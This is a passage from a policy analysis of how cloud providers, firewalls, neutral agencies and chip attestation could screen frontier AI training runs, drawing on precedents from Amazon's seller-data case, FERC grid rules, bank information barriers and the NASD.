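The standard terms protect a customer's content fairly well. Amazon promises not to access or use it except to run its services or to comply with the law. The legal exception is normal, but it means a screening law could override the promise. Amazon defines content as what the customer stores or processes on its machines, along with the results. That clearly includes a model's weights and training data, but probably not a record of how much power the chips drew.

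Microsoft's data protection terms illustrate the weaker protection of usage data. Recent versions let Microsoft compile statistics from usage logs, without reading customers' content, for purposes that include capacity planning and "product strategy". Read broadly, product strategy could include deciding when to release a MAI model. But the terms allow only processing that is incidental to serving the customer, so Microsoft couldn't safely rely on that reading. Where Article 6(2) applies, it would forbid using the statistics this way, whatever the contract allowed. Elsewhere, a developer would need to have a confidentiality clause that names telemetry or argue that its training schedule is a trade secret.

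Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all suspend a customer. Amazon can do so immediately, on notice, if it determines that the customer's activity poses a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. Google usually gives customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but it can suspend them at once if it reasonably believes the law requires it. Google also agrees to explain the basis for a suspension on request, unless the law forbids it. Microsoft agrees to suspend services only as far as reasonably necessary, and normally to give reasonable notice first.

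If the alarm turns out to be false, a court can ask whether Google's belief was reasonable. Amazon's right depends on what Amazon "determines", which leaves a customer less to challenge, though US contract law generally requires companies to use such discretion in good faith. Amazon's standard terms also keep the customer responsible for fees during a suspension, exclude compensation for lost profits, and cap other damages at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Anthropic seems to have negotiated better terms on fees, since its minimum payments reportedly depend on the provider delivering the capacity.

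### A ten-day suspension

Suppose the US has a screening law, and a provider's classifier flags a rival's training run as undeclared. The rival had declared it, but under a subsidiary's name. The provider suspends the run, takes ten days to find the mistake, and then gives back all 60,000 chips.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, ten days of idle chips cost $29 million. By the rough method used earlier for a four-week delay, pushing back Anthropic's growth by ten days would also reduce its revenue in that quarter by about 4 percent, or $670 million. Even if that estimate is too high, the lost revenue could still be many times the rental cost.

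The developer's quickest option is to enforce its contract. It can appeal to the provider's managers on the first day and ask a court for an emergency order soon after. A US judge can rule on such a request within days, but the developer would have to show that it was likely to win and that money couldn't repair the harm. A judge would also hesitate to restart a possibly illegal training run before anyone had checked it. The developer might later recover the $29 million in damages if the provider had acted unreasonably, but under standard terms it couldn't recover the lost profits.

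The EU's Digital Markets Act would apply to the suspension only if the provider also misused data. For example, if the review revealed that the developer planned to launch in March, and the provider's own lab moved its launch to February as a result, that would break Article 6(2), provided that the Act covered both the provider and the developer. The developer would need evidence of what the lab knew, which it would probably lack. It could complain to the European Commission, which has no obligation to act, or sue in a national court.

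The Commission aims to reach a decision within 12 months of opening a case, and its first two fines took about 13 months. Capacity, a trade publication, reports that the Commission had only 19 of the 80 staff it had planned for supervising the DMA. The Commission can order temporary measures in urgent cases, but it would struggle to prepare an order within the ten days.

| Rule | Would it catch the suspension? | Who could act | Likely time |
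|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Possibly, if the provider acted unreasonably | The developer | Days or weeks for an emergency order; a year or more for damages |
| DMA | Only if the provider used the data to compete | The Commission; the developer in a national court | About a year after the Commission opens a case |
| EU Data Act | No, but it gives a right to leave | The developer | Up to three months in the normal case |
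| EU Article 102 | Only if the provider is dominant and abused its position | The Commission, national authorities or the developer | Usually years |
| US Sherman Act | Very unlikely | The developer, the FTC or the Justice Department | Years |
| UK conduct rules | Not yet | The CMA | Nine months or more before any rule exists |

Most of these answers would be the same if the provider had made up the alarm, because the developer would have to prove the motive from records the provider holds. Comparing suspensions across customers might reveal a pattern, but none of these rules requires providers to publish information about suspensions.

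A developer with enough bargaining power could protect itself better before the run begins. Its contract could require the provider to finish any review within 48 hours, suspend fees during the review and pay a fixed sum for each day beyond the deadline. The contract would have to exempt delays that the government ordered. Anthropic and OpenAI can probably negotiate such terms. A start-up renting its first large cluster probably can't, and is also less able to survive a ten-day delay.

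## Would firewalls inside the cloud companies work?

Firewalls could probably stop most leaks of a rival's secrets to the provider's own AI lab, as long as someone outside the company checks that the firewalls work. They would do much less to prevent slow or biased reviews, because a provider can delay a rival without sharing any information with its lab. A firewall, which banks call an information barrier, is a set of rules and access controls that stops one part of a company from passing information to another. It is the mildest of the proposed remedies because the cloud platform and the AI lab both keep their current owner.

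### What a firewall would contain

There doesn't seem to be a detailed published design for compute screening, but other industries' rules suggest what one could include. The time limits here are illustrative.

| Part | How it might work | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate screening unit | It reports to a committee of the board, and its staff's pay doesn't depend on cloud sales or the AI lab | Pressure to obstruct a rival or to approve a big customer's run |
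| Data for screening only | The unit deletes raw measurements 90 days after clearing a run | Leaks, and later use in business planning |
| Logged access | Software records who opened which file, and an outside auditor holds a copy | Leaks that nobody can trace |
| Limits on transfers | Screening staff wait a year before joining the AI lab | Secrets that employees carry in their heads |
| Written reasons | The unit records why it is holding a run on the day the hold begins | Excuses invented afterwards |
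| Deadline | The unit decides within five working days, and further questions don't restart the clock | Delay |
| Appeal | Someone outside the company rules within days | Mistaken or unfair refusals |
| Same tests for the company's own runs | The unit uses one formula for counting compute and one set of questions | Double standards |

Some of these parts conflict with other aims. Deleting data quickly protects a rival's secrets, but the rival may need the same data to show that an alarm was false. The unit should therefore keep the data that led to any hold until the time for an appeal has passed. There also needs to be a rule for what happens when the unit misses a deadline. Letting the run go ahead could allow a dangerous one to proceed, but keeping it on hold would defeat the purpose of the deadline. Sending undecided cases to the regulator is probably the least bad answer.

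If screeners had to wait a year before joining the lab, the training schedules they had seen would probably be out of date by then. But the wait wouldn't stop a screener from leaving for a different AI company. California, where several of the leading labs are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so the customer would have to rely on the screener's duty of confidentiality.

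A bigger difficulty is that the provider's engineers and capacity planners already have much of the sensitive information. A firewall around the screening files alone would protect only what the customer had to declare, so a useful one would have to cover those engineers and planners too. Even then, it wouldn't cover what a partner such as Anthropic has agreed to share with Amazon.

### Amazon and its sellers' data

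Amazon's online shop is the best-documented test of a firewall at a large cloud company. Amazon competes there with independent sellers whose sales it can see, much as a cloud company can see a rival's chip use. Amazon's internal policy let employees use confidential information only as far as their jobs required, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40462* (2022). Amazon also barred its private-label business, which develops Amazon's own brands, from using data about individual sellers.

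The technical controls were much weaker than the policy. The European Commission found that every employee in Amazon's retail and marketplace business technically had access to the central system that held individual sellers' data. The House Judiciary Committee (2022) set out its evidence against Amazon in a letter to the US attorney general, which quotes what a former employee told congressional staff: "It's a candy shop, everyone can have access to anything they want." The letter also cites a Politico report on a 2015 internal audit. The audit warned senior managers that 4,700 people working on Amazon's own sales had unauthorised access to sensitive seller data, and it identified one employee who had used that access to improve sales. Managers planned fixes, but a former security employee said the problems lasted until at least 2018.

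In July 2019 an Amazon lawyer testified to the committee that the company didn't use seller data to compete with sellers. Ten days later its general counsel wrote that the private-label business did use data aggregated across sellers. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that private-label staff had looked up individual sellers' data too. The paper had interviewed more than 20 former employees and seen internal documents. In one case, an employee pulled a year of a seller's data while researching a seat cushion, and Amazon later launched its own cushion.

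The Journal also found that the line between individual and aggregated data could be meaningless. One company made 99.95 percent of the sales of a type of car-boot organiser, but Amazon treated the product's sales figures as aggregated because the share was below 100 percent. Frontier training would raise the same problem, because a cloud company may host only two or three customers that train frontier models. Its AI lab would learn nearly as much from a total for "large training customers" as from Anthropic's individual data.

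Amazon disputes much of this. It told the committee that its own investigation of the two products in the Journal's report had found only one former employee involved, who had used only aggregated data and complied with the policy. But Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, testified that he couldn't guarantee that nobody had ever broken the policy. In its *Response to House Judiciary Committee letter on seller data*, Amazon argues that using store data to develop own brands is normal in retail, and that it took extra steps to reassure sellers. Amazon refused to give the committee the records of its investigations, so outsiders can't check its account. The committee asked the Justice Department to consider whether Amazon had obstructed Congress, but this doesn't appear to have led to charges.

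The European Commission opened its own investigation in July 2019 and came to think that employees were only part of the problem. Software made most of Amazon's retail decisions, and sellers' private data flowed directly into the tools that chose products, set prices and ordered stock. Banning employees from looking up the data doesn't prevent that. A cloud company could make the same mistake if it fed a rival's reservations into a forecasting program that its own AI lab used for planning, even if nobody at the lab opened the rival's file.

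In December 2022 the Commission made promises by Amazon legally binding and closed the case without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised that its retail business wouldn't use sellers' non-public data to compete with them. The promise covers software as well as employees, and aggregated as well as individual data, so it addresses both of the earlier weaknesses. After competitors and others commented on a first draft, Amazon also had to set up controls to monitor and audit its retail arm's access to the data. An independent trustee checks compliance, and sellers can complain to it.

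Amazon would owe 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it broke its commitments, or about $70 million a day on its 2022 revenue. The Commission could instead fine it up to 10 percent of annual turnover without having to prove a breach of antitrust law, as SCL's *European Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* (2022) explains. The data promise lasts five and a half years, until about the middle of 2028. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, accepted a similar promise in November 2023 and approved a trustee three months later, according to its *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*.

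Amazon therefore went more than seven years between its internal audit and an enforceable firewall. Neither regulator appears to have fined Amazon for breaking the promise since, but it's hard to tell how well the firewall has worked because the trustees' findings don't seem to be public. There is some weak evidence that seller data still leak. Shopifreaks' *Amazon still has an employee-access black market problem* (2026), a newsletter item based on a Bloomberg report, describes middlemen who sell access to Amazon employees willing to trade inside information. One seller said a stranger who contacted him already had his confidential records. Bribery is a different problem from Amazon competing with its sellers, but a screening unit with valuable secrets would face it too.

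### Grid companies and power traders

American electricity companies have a similar conflict of interest. Many sell power and also own transmission lines that their competitors need. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let them keep both businesses but required the employees who run the grid to work independently of those who sell power. FERC calls this "functional unbundling" (FindLaw, *FERC Standards of Conduct and Business Support Functions*).

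The current version has three main rules, according to FERC's *The Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers Include Three Primary Rules*. Grid staff and marketing staff must work independently. Nobody may pass non-public information about the grid to marketing staff. And companies must publish information that helps outsiders detect favouritism, including staff transfers between the two sides. If grid information leaks to marketing staff, the company must normally publish it immediately so that competitors have it too. If the information belongs to a customer, the company publishes only a notice that the leak happened. Cloud companies would need something like the notice procedure, since publishing a developer's training schedule would make the leak worse.

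FERC's 2008 regulations also have a separate section on non-discrimination, which requires a grid owner to process similar requests in the same manner and within the same period. A developer waiting five weeks for a one-week review would want this rule. FERC evidently didn't expect that a ban on sharing information would be enough to prevent slow service.

FERC also had trouble deciding how far the separation should extend. In 2003 it widened the rules to keep grid staff apart from a broad class of "energy affiliates". Companies found the wider rules difficult to apply, and a court struck them down for gas pipelines. In 2008 FERC went back to separating employees by the work they do, as the law firm Bracewell recounts in *Employee Function Replaces Corporate Separation*. The court had objected mainly that FERC showed no real evidence of abuse by the additional affiliates. A regulator of cloud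 companies could easily face the same objection, because firewalls are most needed where outsiders can't see what is happening, and evidence of abuse will be thin there.

FERC has enforced its rules, but the record is hard to interpret. In 2003 the energy company Williams and its pipeline Transco agreed to pay $20 million to settle a FERC investigation of the pipeline's dealings with Williams's own trading business. Companies also report breaches themselves, and FERC typically closes minor ones without a penalty. These cases show that the rules have some force, but nobody knows how many breaches went unnoticed, and there doesn't seem to be a study that isolates the rules' effect. After the first few years, FERC itself concluded in 1999 that grid owners still had opportunities to discriminate, and it encouraged them to hand control of their lines to independent operators.

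### Information barriers in banks

An investment bank may advise a company on a secret merger while the bank's traders buy and sell that company's shares. Since 1988, US law has required securities firms to maintain and enforce written policies against misusing confidential information like this. Banks typically keep deal files away from traders, record whom they tell about a deal, and maintain a watch list of companies so compliance staff can look for suspiciously timed trades.

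The penalties have sometimes been large. In 2024 Morgan Stanley agreed to pay about $249 million over leaks of customers' plans to sell big blocks of shares, and the charges included failing to enforce its information barriers. In 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion over a different conflict, in which investment bankers influenced the firms' supposedly independent share research. The firms had to separate their research analysts from their bankers and stop tying analysts' pay to banking business.

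Researchers disagree about how well the barriers stop leaks. The economists Rainer Haselmann, Christian Leuz and Sebastian Schreiber found that German banks trading in their corporate borrowers' shares tended to buy in the two weeks before good news and sell before bad news, even when the news was unscheduled. This strongly suggests information was reaching the traders. John Griffin, Tao Shu and Selim Topaloglu looked for similar trading through US investment banks' connections and found little evidence of it. They suggested that institutions avoid using inside information in ways that investigators could trace. If both results are right, barriers seem to work better where people expect to get caught.

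Firewalls inside cloud companies would be harder to check than firewalls inside banks. A bank makes thousands of dated trades, which a regulator can compare with the dates of announcements. An AI lab launches only a few important models a year, and it can always give an ordinary reason for launching one early. Auditors would have to look for the leak itself, because they could rarely prove it from its effects.

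### Who can get around a firewall?

Senior executives are a gap in any firewall. A hyperscaler's chief executive is responsible for both the cloud business and the AI lab, and may decide how to divide scarce chips between them, which would be hard without knowing when a big customer's training run will end. FERC's independence rule applies to employees who do day-to-day grid or marketing work, so an executive can supervise both sides, provided they don't pass on what they learn. A cloud rule could limit executives to summaries without customers' names. But there are so few frontier customers that executives could often guess the names, and any chief executive would want to be told before the news broke if the company suspended Anthropic's largest run.

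A screener could also tell a friend in the AI lab what was in a rival's file, and the log would show only that the screener opened it. Transfer limits and training reduce this risk but don't remove it. The grid rules require annual training, according to El Paso Electric (2022), a utility that has to follow them.

Defenders of firewalls can fairly reply that good logs would still make leaking much riskier than it was at Amazon before 2018. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026) already describes such a system for shoppers' personal data, in which software controls what each service may receive and records every decision. An outside auditor could check these records without warning, or plant fake customer files and see who opened them. Someone at the AI lab who wanted a rival's schedule would then need an accomplice whose access to it had been logged.

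The other reply is that cloud companies would lose customers by betraying their trust. Some customers do act on distrust. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Walmart, which competes with Amazon in retail, was telling some of its technology suppliers not to use AWS for the services they provided to it. But Amazon's independent sellers had less choice. The European Commission estimated that Amazon had at least 60 percent of the market for marketplace services in Germany, France and Spain, and many sellers were too small to bargain. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a stronger position because they rent from all three hyperscalers. They can still punish only the breaches they discover, so this reply also depends on logs and audits.

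### Decisions that need no leak

Slow and biased decisions are much harder for a firewall to prevent. Anyone running a screening unit at Google would know that delaying OpenAI would help Google, even with no contact with the Gemini team. In the Amazon case, the Commission was also worried that Amazon's rules for choosing the offer that shoppers buy with one click favoured its own goods. Blocking the flow of sellers' data wouldn't have fixed that, so Amazon had to promise separately to judge all offers by the same criteria.

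Separate management and pay can still help. Ohad Kadan and colleagues found that after the 2003 settlement with the banks and related reforms, analysts whose firms did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. But they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations. A similar reform at a cloud company might stop screeners from openly favouring an important customer but leave them slow to report it.

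Auditors could also compare how long reviews take, though this would catch only crude bias. Suppose a provider reviews 20 runs in a year, five of them from one rival. If those five were the slowest, auditors would have good reason to question the provider, because the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 15,500. But a clever provider would delay only the run that mattered most. That run would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the slowest even without bias, so the delay would be weak evidence.

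The deadline would limit the damage from such a delay to about a week. Written reasons and identical tests would make it harder to invent a pretext, but a screener could still honestly call a doubtful reading suspicious, and acting on it would benefit the whole company. Even with a $10 billion fine, a regulator would have to catch and prove about one in three deliberate delays to reach the $3.4 billion expected penalty in the earlier worked example. That rate looks very optimistic when the evidence is a single slow review with a plausible reason. The difficulty of proving a deliberate delay is the best argument for giving the decision to someone outside the company.

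## Could a neutral body do the screening instead?

A neutral screener, a public or private body with no stake in any AI developer, could do most of the work. It could collect developers' plans, investigate alarms and decide whether a training run should stop. The cloud provider would still have to report how many chips a customer uses, and switch them off if the screener ordered it. But it would lose its best excuse for delaying a rival. In the earlier worked example, a screening duty cut the gain a provider would need to justify interference from $4.5 billion to $1.3 billion, because the duty made delay look legitimate. With a neutral screener doing the reviewing, that figure should return to roughly $4.5 billion.

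A government agency is probably the best choice, because it can demand answers from everyone and doesn't depend on cloud companies for its income. It also has serious weaknesses, including slowness and political pressure.

### Three possible designs

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for how a neutral body would screen computing power. The table shows how each design might work, with illustrative deadlines.

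| | Government agency | Licensed private auditors | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | The agency sees the developer's plans and a usage total from each provider | Auditors see the developer's internal records; a regulator sees their report | The body sees developers' plans and telemetry from all providers |
| Who decides | Agency officials | Auditors report problems; the regulator decides whether to stop a run | Professional staff, under a board with a majority of outsiders |
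| How fast | Five working days, by law | Days if auditors are already on site, otherwise weeks | Five working days, under its own rules |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or a levy on large runs | Developers, directly or through a shared fund | All providers, in proportion to their AI chips |
| Who can appeal | The developer, to an independent panel and then a court | The developer, to the regulator and then a court | The developer, to the regulator and then a court |

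Under the agency design, providers would report little more than billed chip-hours, which Egan and Heim propose using to estimate total calculations. An office that received totals from every provider could also spot a run split between several clouds, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft wouldn't need to tell each other what their customers were doing. Each provider would also have to report its own lab's usage, which is harder to check because there may be no invoice.

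Parts of this design already exist. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ calculations. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, also required American developers to report directly to the government.

Private auditors would be better at finding out how a developer uses its chips, since they could read its records and question its engineers. An industry body would know the hardware well and wouldn't need money from Congress. But it would hold detailed data on every developer and depend on those developers' competitors for income.

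### One training run under the agency design

Suppose a developer books the same 60,000 H100 chips as in the earlier examples, for 90 days, from a provider with a competing lab. The provider confirms that the customer is a real company and asks nothing about the project. The developer tells the agency who owns it, what it plans to train and when it expects to finish. The developer estimates that the run will take 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations.

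Every week, the provider sends the agency the chip-hours used by every large customer, so that a request for data doesn't reveal whom the agency suspects. This run should use 129.6 million chip-hours (60,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days), enough for 4.7 × 10²⁶ calculations at peak speed. The developer's estimate implies 34 percent utilisation, which is plausible. If the developer had declared only 0.9 × 10²⁶, the implied utilisation would be 19 percent, and the agency would ask why it was so low.

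By day 60, the agency expects 86.4 million chip-hours, but the provider's reports add up to 97.2 million. A subsidiary of the developer has been renting another 15,000 chips since day 30. The developer says these chips are running finished models for its users. The agency suspects they are part of the training run. If they stayed on it until day 90, the run would be about a sixth larger than declared.

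A usage total can't settle this dispute. The provider could probably help by checking whether the two groups of chips are exchanging data, but asking it would reveal what the dispute was about. The agency should therefore start with the developer's own job records. (Chips that can prove what they have been computing might eventually make this easier.)

If the agency still has doubts after five working days, it could order a pause on the extra 15,000 chips and let the main run continue. If the developer appealed and won three days later, the idle chips would have cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour, compared with $29 million for the ten-day suspension of the whole cluster in the earlier example. If the chips really were serving users, the pause would also have disrupted the developer's business.

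The provider still knows how many chips the developer booked and for how long, has the telemetry it needs to run the machines, and learns from the pause order that its rival has a problem with the agency. But it doesn't learn what the developer is training, how large a run it declared, who its investors are or why the agency objected. Firewalls and rules on data use would still have to cover everything the provider can see as the host.

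### What happened at Nasdaq

American share trading went through a similar reform. In 1939 the industry set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) under a 1938 law to police its own members. In 1971 the NASD launched the Nasdaq stock market, which it both owned and policed. Committees of its members decided which firms could join and which to discipline. Market makers, firms that profit by buying shares at one price and selling them at a slightly higher one, had great influence on these committees.

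In the early 1990s, market makers disliked how some small brokerages were using Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US share markets, began a formal inquiry in autumn 1994 and published its findings in August 1996. It found that from 1993 a New York committee, made up largely of people from market-making firms, had encouraged close scrutiny of applicants likely to use the system heavily. This scrutiny "sometimes delayed these applications substantially". The NASD also made some applicants meet conditions that weren't in its rules. A rival AI developer might fear a very similar slow review from a cloud provider.

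The NASD was much gentler with the market makers, some of whom broke the rules by refusing to trade at the prices they had advertised. The SEC counted the formal cases the NASD brought over these refusals against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. There were two in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994. In 1995, after the NASD learned that the SEC was concerned, there were 13. The small brokerages filed several thousand complaints about such refusals in 1994, and a NASD committee excluded most of them using criteria that conflicted with the NASD's own rule. The same conflict of interest had made the NASD too strict with some firms and too lenient with others.

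The NASD had also known since 1990 of evidence that market makers were keeping the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide, but it failed to investigate properly. A 1994 study by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz brought the problem to public attention. The NASD settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It maintained that it had genuine regulatory concerns about the small brokerages, and the SEC didn't rule on whether any particular application deserved to succeed.

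The NASD began reforming before the SEC had finished its investigation. In November 1994 it appointed a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, which recommended in September 1995 that the NASD separate policing from running the market. In 1996 the NASD moved the two functions into separate subsidiaries. People from outside the industry got half the seats on both subsidiaries' boards and a majority on the parent's. The NASD's settlement with the SEC also required legally trained hearing officers, uniform guidelines for admitting members, and records detailed enough to reconstruct trading. The NASD committed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and staff.

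As one of the changes, the NASD agreed to deal with complaints about refused trades during the trading day, so that a firm with a valid complaint could still trade. Complaints had previously taken months, and even a firm that proved its case didn't get the trade. A developer with a stalled run needs a similarly quick appeal, because winning a year later wouldn't give it back its launch date.

The split left both subsidiaries under the same parent and created a new problem. The SEC (2005) reported that Nasdaq employees had noticed suspicious trading by a firm called MarketXT and hadn't told NASD Regulation, the policing subsidiary. Nasdaq had paid that subsidiary more than $138 million over 2002 and 2003 to be its main regulator. A neutral compute screener could miss things in the same way if a provider's engineers noticed something alarming that didn't show up in a weekly usage total and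 didn't report it. The law could require them to report any clear warning sign on a short list, which the government should write.

Full separation took another decade. The NASD was still selling its Nasdaq shares in February 2005, and in its review of that year it expected the separation to be complete once Nasdaq became a registered exchange, which happened in 2006. Nasdaq's application to the SEC included a rule requiring the exchange to contract out certain regulatory functions. In 2007 the NASD merged with the policing arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which still oversees American brokers.

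Some of the conflict remains. FINRA is funded largely by fees from the firms it polices. Exchanges are still legally responsible for policing their own markets, and they pay FINRA to do part of that work. They can take it back, as the New York Stock Exchange did with much of its market surveillance in 2016. But rival dealers no longer decide whether a brokerage may join, and that part of the reform matters most for cloud screening.

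### Staff, capture and political pressure

An agency would compete with AI companies for the few people who understand frontier training. Smith, Microsoft's president, accepts that agencies may lack skilled staff, move slowly and fall under the influence of the companies they oversee. According to a summary relayed by KBY Technologies, he proposes more public investment, objective regulators and judicial review. Microsoft writes in its white paper that governments "need not build this capacity from scratch" and should use existing industry practices while keeping the important decisions for themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Asks Congress to Let the Government Halt Dangerous AI Models* that Smith also points to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and argues that the US could hire quickly if Congress paid for it.

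Microsoft makes this argument about testing models, but its plan leaves the checks on cloud customers to providers. The argument is stronger for checks on customers, because comparing chip-hours with a developer's plans takes a few good engineers and accountants, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities is a research problem. Suppose the hyperscalers host 60 runs a year, each the size of the one above. At $2 per chip-hour, customers would pay about $15.6 billion for the chips. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise nearly $16 million, enough for 40 staff at $300,000 each. Hiring them might take time, as the European Commission's shortage of staff for the Digital Markets Act suggests.

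Capture is harder to fix with money. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not approve a single new major airline in 40 years. A captured compute screener might treat Anthropic and Google equally well and still shut out newcomers. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, notes in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies are asking for an AI-only regulator and immunity from laws against collusion. That is a good reason to be especially suspicious of having an industry body do the screening.

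Critics of the big technology companies don't all agree with Teachout. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency because the government keeps stretching old laws to fit new technology. Microsoft has favoured something similar for years. Smith (2023) told a Senate committee that the company supported a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. According to Faisal, Microsoft concedes that regulation could entrench large AI companies, including itself, but argues that the biggest firms can bend voluntary standards even more easily. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that an agency would resist capture.

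Government officials can also be partial without owning shares in any company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market worldwide, on cybersecurity grounds. The following month the administration pressed OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, as The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026) recounts. Both restrictions were later eased. Smith complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and Fortune (2026) reports that legal experts doubted whether the government's decision could have survived a court challenge. An agency with vague powers over computing could restrict a training run in progress in the same way.

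Judicial review would help most against that kind of decision, because a court can ask which rule the agency applied and what evidence it had. It would help less with delays. US courts can order an agency to stop delaying unreasonably, but the case could easily outlast a 90-day run. A law that set clear criteria, required written reasons and created a fast appeals panel would protect developers better than a right to sue alone.

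### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to please its client. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

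The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. But a regulator could easily copy all the changes by collecting fees from developers, choosing the auditor for each one and sending a second team to repeat some of the checks.

Outside scrutiny of AI developers is already growing. Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit evaluator, have tested leading companies' models with the companies' agreement. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models before release, as Fortune reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going further by placing evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Giella. Such evaluators could probably have settled the dispute over the 15,000 chips within a day.

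Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An annual audit could check whether a developer had reported its training runs honestly, but it would come too late to resolve an alarm raised during a run.

None of these schemes appears to cover compute providers as hosts. Google may face scrutiny as the developer of Gemini, but apparently nobody has to audit how Google Cloud treats OpenAI. Extending the audits to hosting would be a modest step, and useful even if providers kept doing the screening.

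### Delay and leaks

A neutral body has no commercial reason to hold up a run, but it may have little reason to hurry either, because officials get blamed for allowing a disaster but rarely for delaying a safe project. Under US merger law, companies must notify the authorities of a large merger and can normally complete it after 30 days if the authorities don't ask for more information. A similar rule could limit delays by letting a training run start on its planned date unless the agency objected in writing beforehand. This might let a dangerous run begin, but the agency could still stop it later.

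The agency would also hold the plans of every frontier developer in one place, so a leak could expose all of them, whereas each cloud provider sees only the work it hosts. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, leaked confidential lists of planned inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, partly through a former board employee whom KPMG had hired. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty. A compute screener's files would be at least as valuable to an AI company as those lists were to KPMG, and foreign intelligence services would want them too.

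The best protection is to collect very little. The agency needs ownership details, a project description, dates and chip-hours, but not a copy of the model or the training data. Inspectors can read sensitive records on the developer's premises without taking them away. The agency should also have the same waiting periods and access logs as a firewall inside a cloud company.

### Carrying out a shutdown order

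The provider has to carry out a shutdown because the chips are in its buildings and it controls access to them. The agency could have a remote switch of its own, but then anyone who broke into the agency's systems might be able to stop every large training run in the country. It is safer to make the provider act, and to leave it as little choice as possible:

- The order names the chips, the start time and the length of the pause, and gives the provider no reasons.
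- The developer gets enough warning to save a copy of the unfinished model, perhaps an hour, unless the agency finds that even an hour would be dangerous.
- A small team at the provider carries out the order and doesn't tell the AI lab.
- The provider keeps the same chips free and returns them when the pause ends. The law decides in advance who pays for the idle time.
- The provider has legal immunity only for what the order told it to do.

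The law would also need to limit the provider's contractual right to suspend customers. Otherwise the provider could ignore the neutral screener and stop the run on its own. A sensible rule would let providers act alone only in an emergency, such as a job that is attacking other computers, and require them to refer the case to the agency within hours.

A provider with a stake in the developer might be slow to obey an order to pause a run. The agency could check by asking for usage figures every hour during the pause, but these would also come from the provider. The problem is worst when the order concerns the provider's own lab. If the agency told Google to pause a Gemini run in a Google data centre, it would want evidence that Google couldn't edit, such as readings from the electricity company's meter or reports from an inspector in the building.

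## Can hardware check a training run without exposing it?

Hardware can do this only in part. Some AI chips can hide a customer's code and data from the cloud company that owns the machines, and produce signed evidence of what they ran. They can't hide how big a training run is or when it ends. Nobody seems to have published a test on the thousands of linked chips that a frontier run needs. If the cloud company also designs the chip, the customer has to trust its competitor not to falsify the evidence.

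### How a chip hides a job and signs for it

Confidential computing stops the provider's software from reading a customer's code and data. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works when Nvidia's AI chips run alongside an Intel processor:

1. The processor sets up a protected area for the job and encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's software never holds.
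2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software that the customer loads. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would be different if anyone had altered the software.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the private one.
4. A verifier, such as the customer or a regulator, confirms that the signature traces back to Intel or Nvidia and that the fingerprint matches the approved software.
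5. Only then does the AI chip release the keys for the session. From that point, the hardware also encrypts traffic between the chips in the machine.

This evidence shows which software started, but not what it did afterwards. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that also fingerprints the data going into a job and the model coming out. The hardware signs these fingerprints together with a number chosen by whoever asked for the evidence, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new. A verifier can then confirm that a certain model came from a certain dataset without seeing either.

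They tested this on one Nvidia H100 with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Recording and signing added at most 5.6 percent to a training job of nearly seven hours, on top of any slowdown from the confidential mode itself. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought that providers couldn't verify such details without looking at a customer's code or data, so this is real progress, though at a scale that is tiny by current standards.

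### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

A developer could use the same approach to prove that a run stayed under a compute limit. Training a standard language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (piece of text) it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters and 27 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations. A counting program inside the protected area could compute this total and sign only a statement that it was below 2 × 10²⁶, so neither the provider nor the regulator would learn the model's size.

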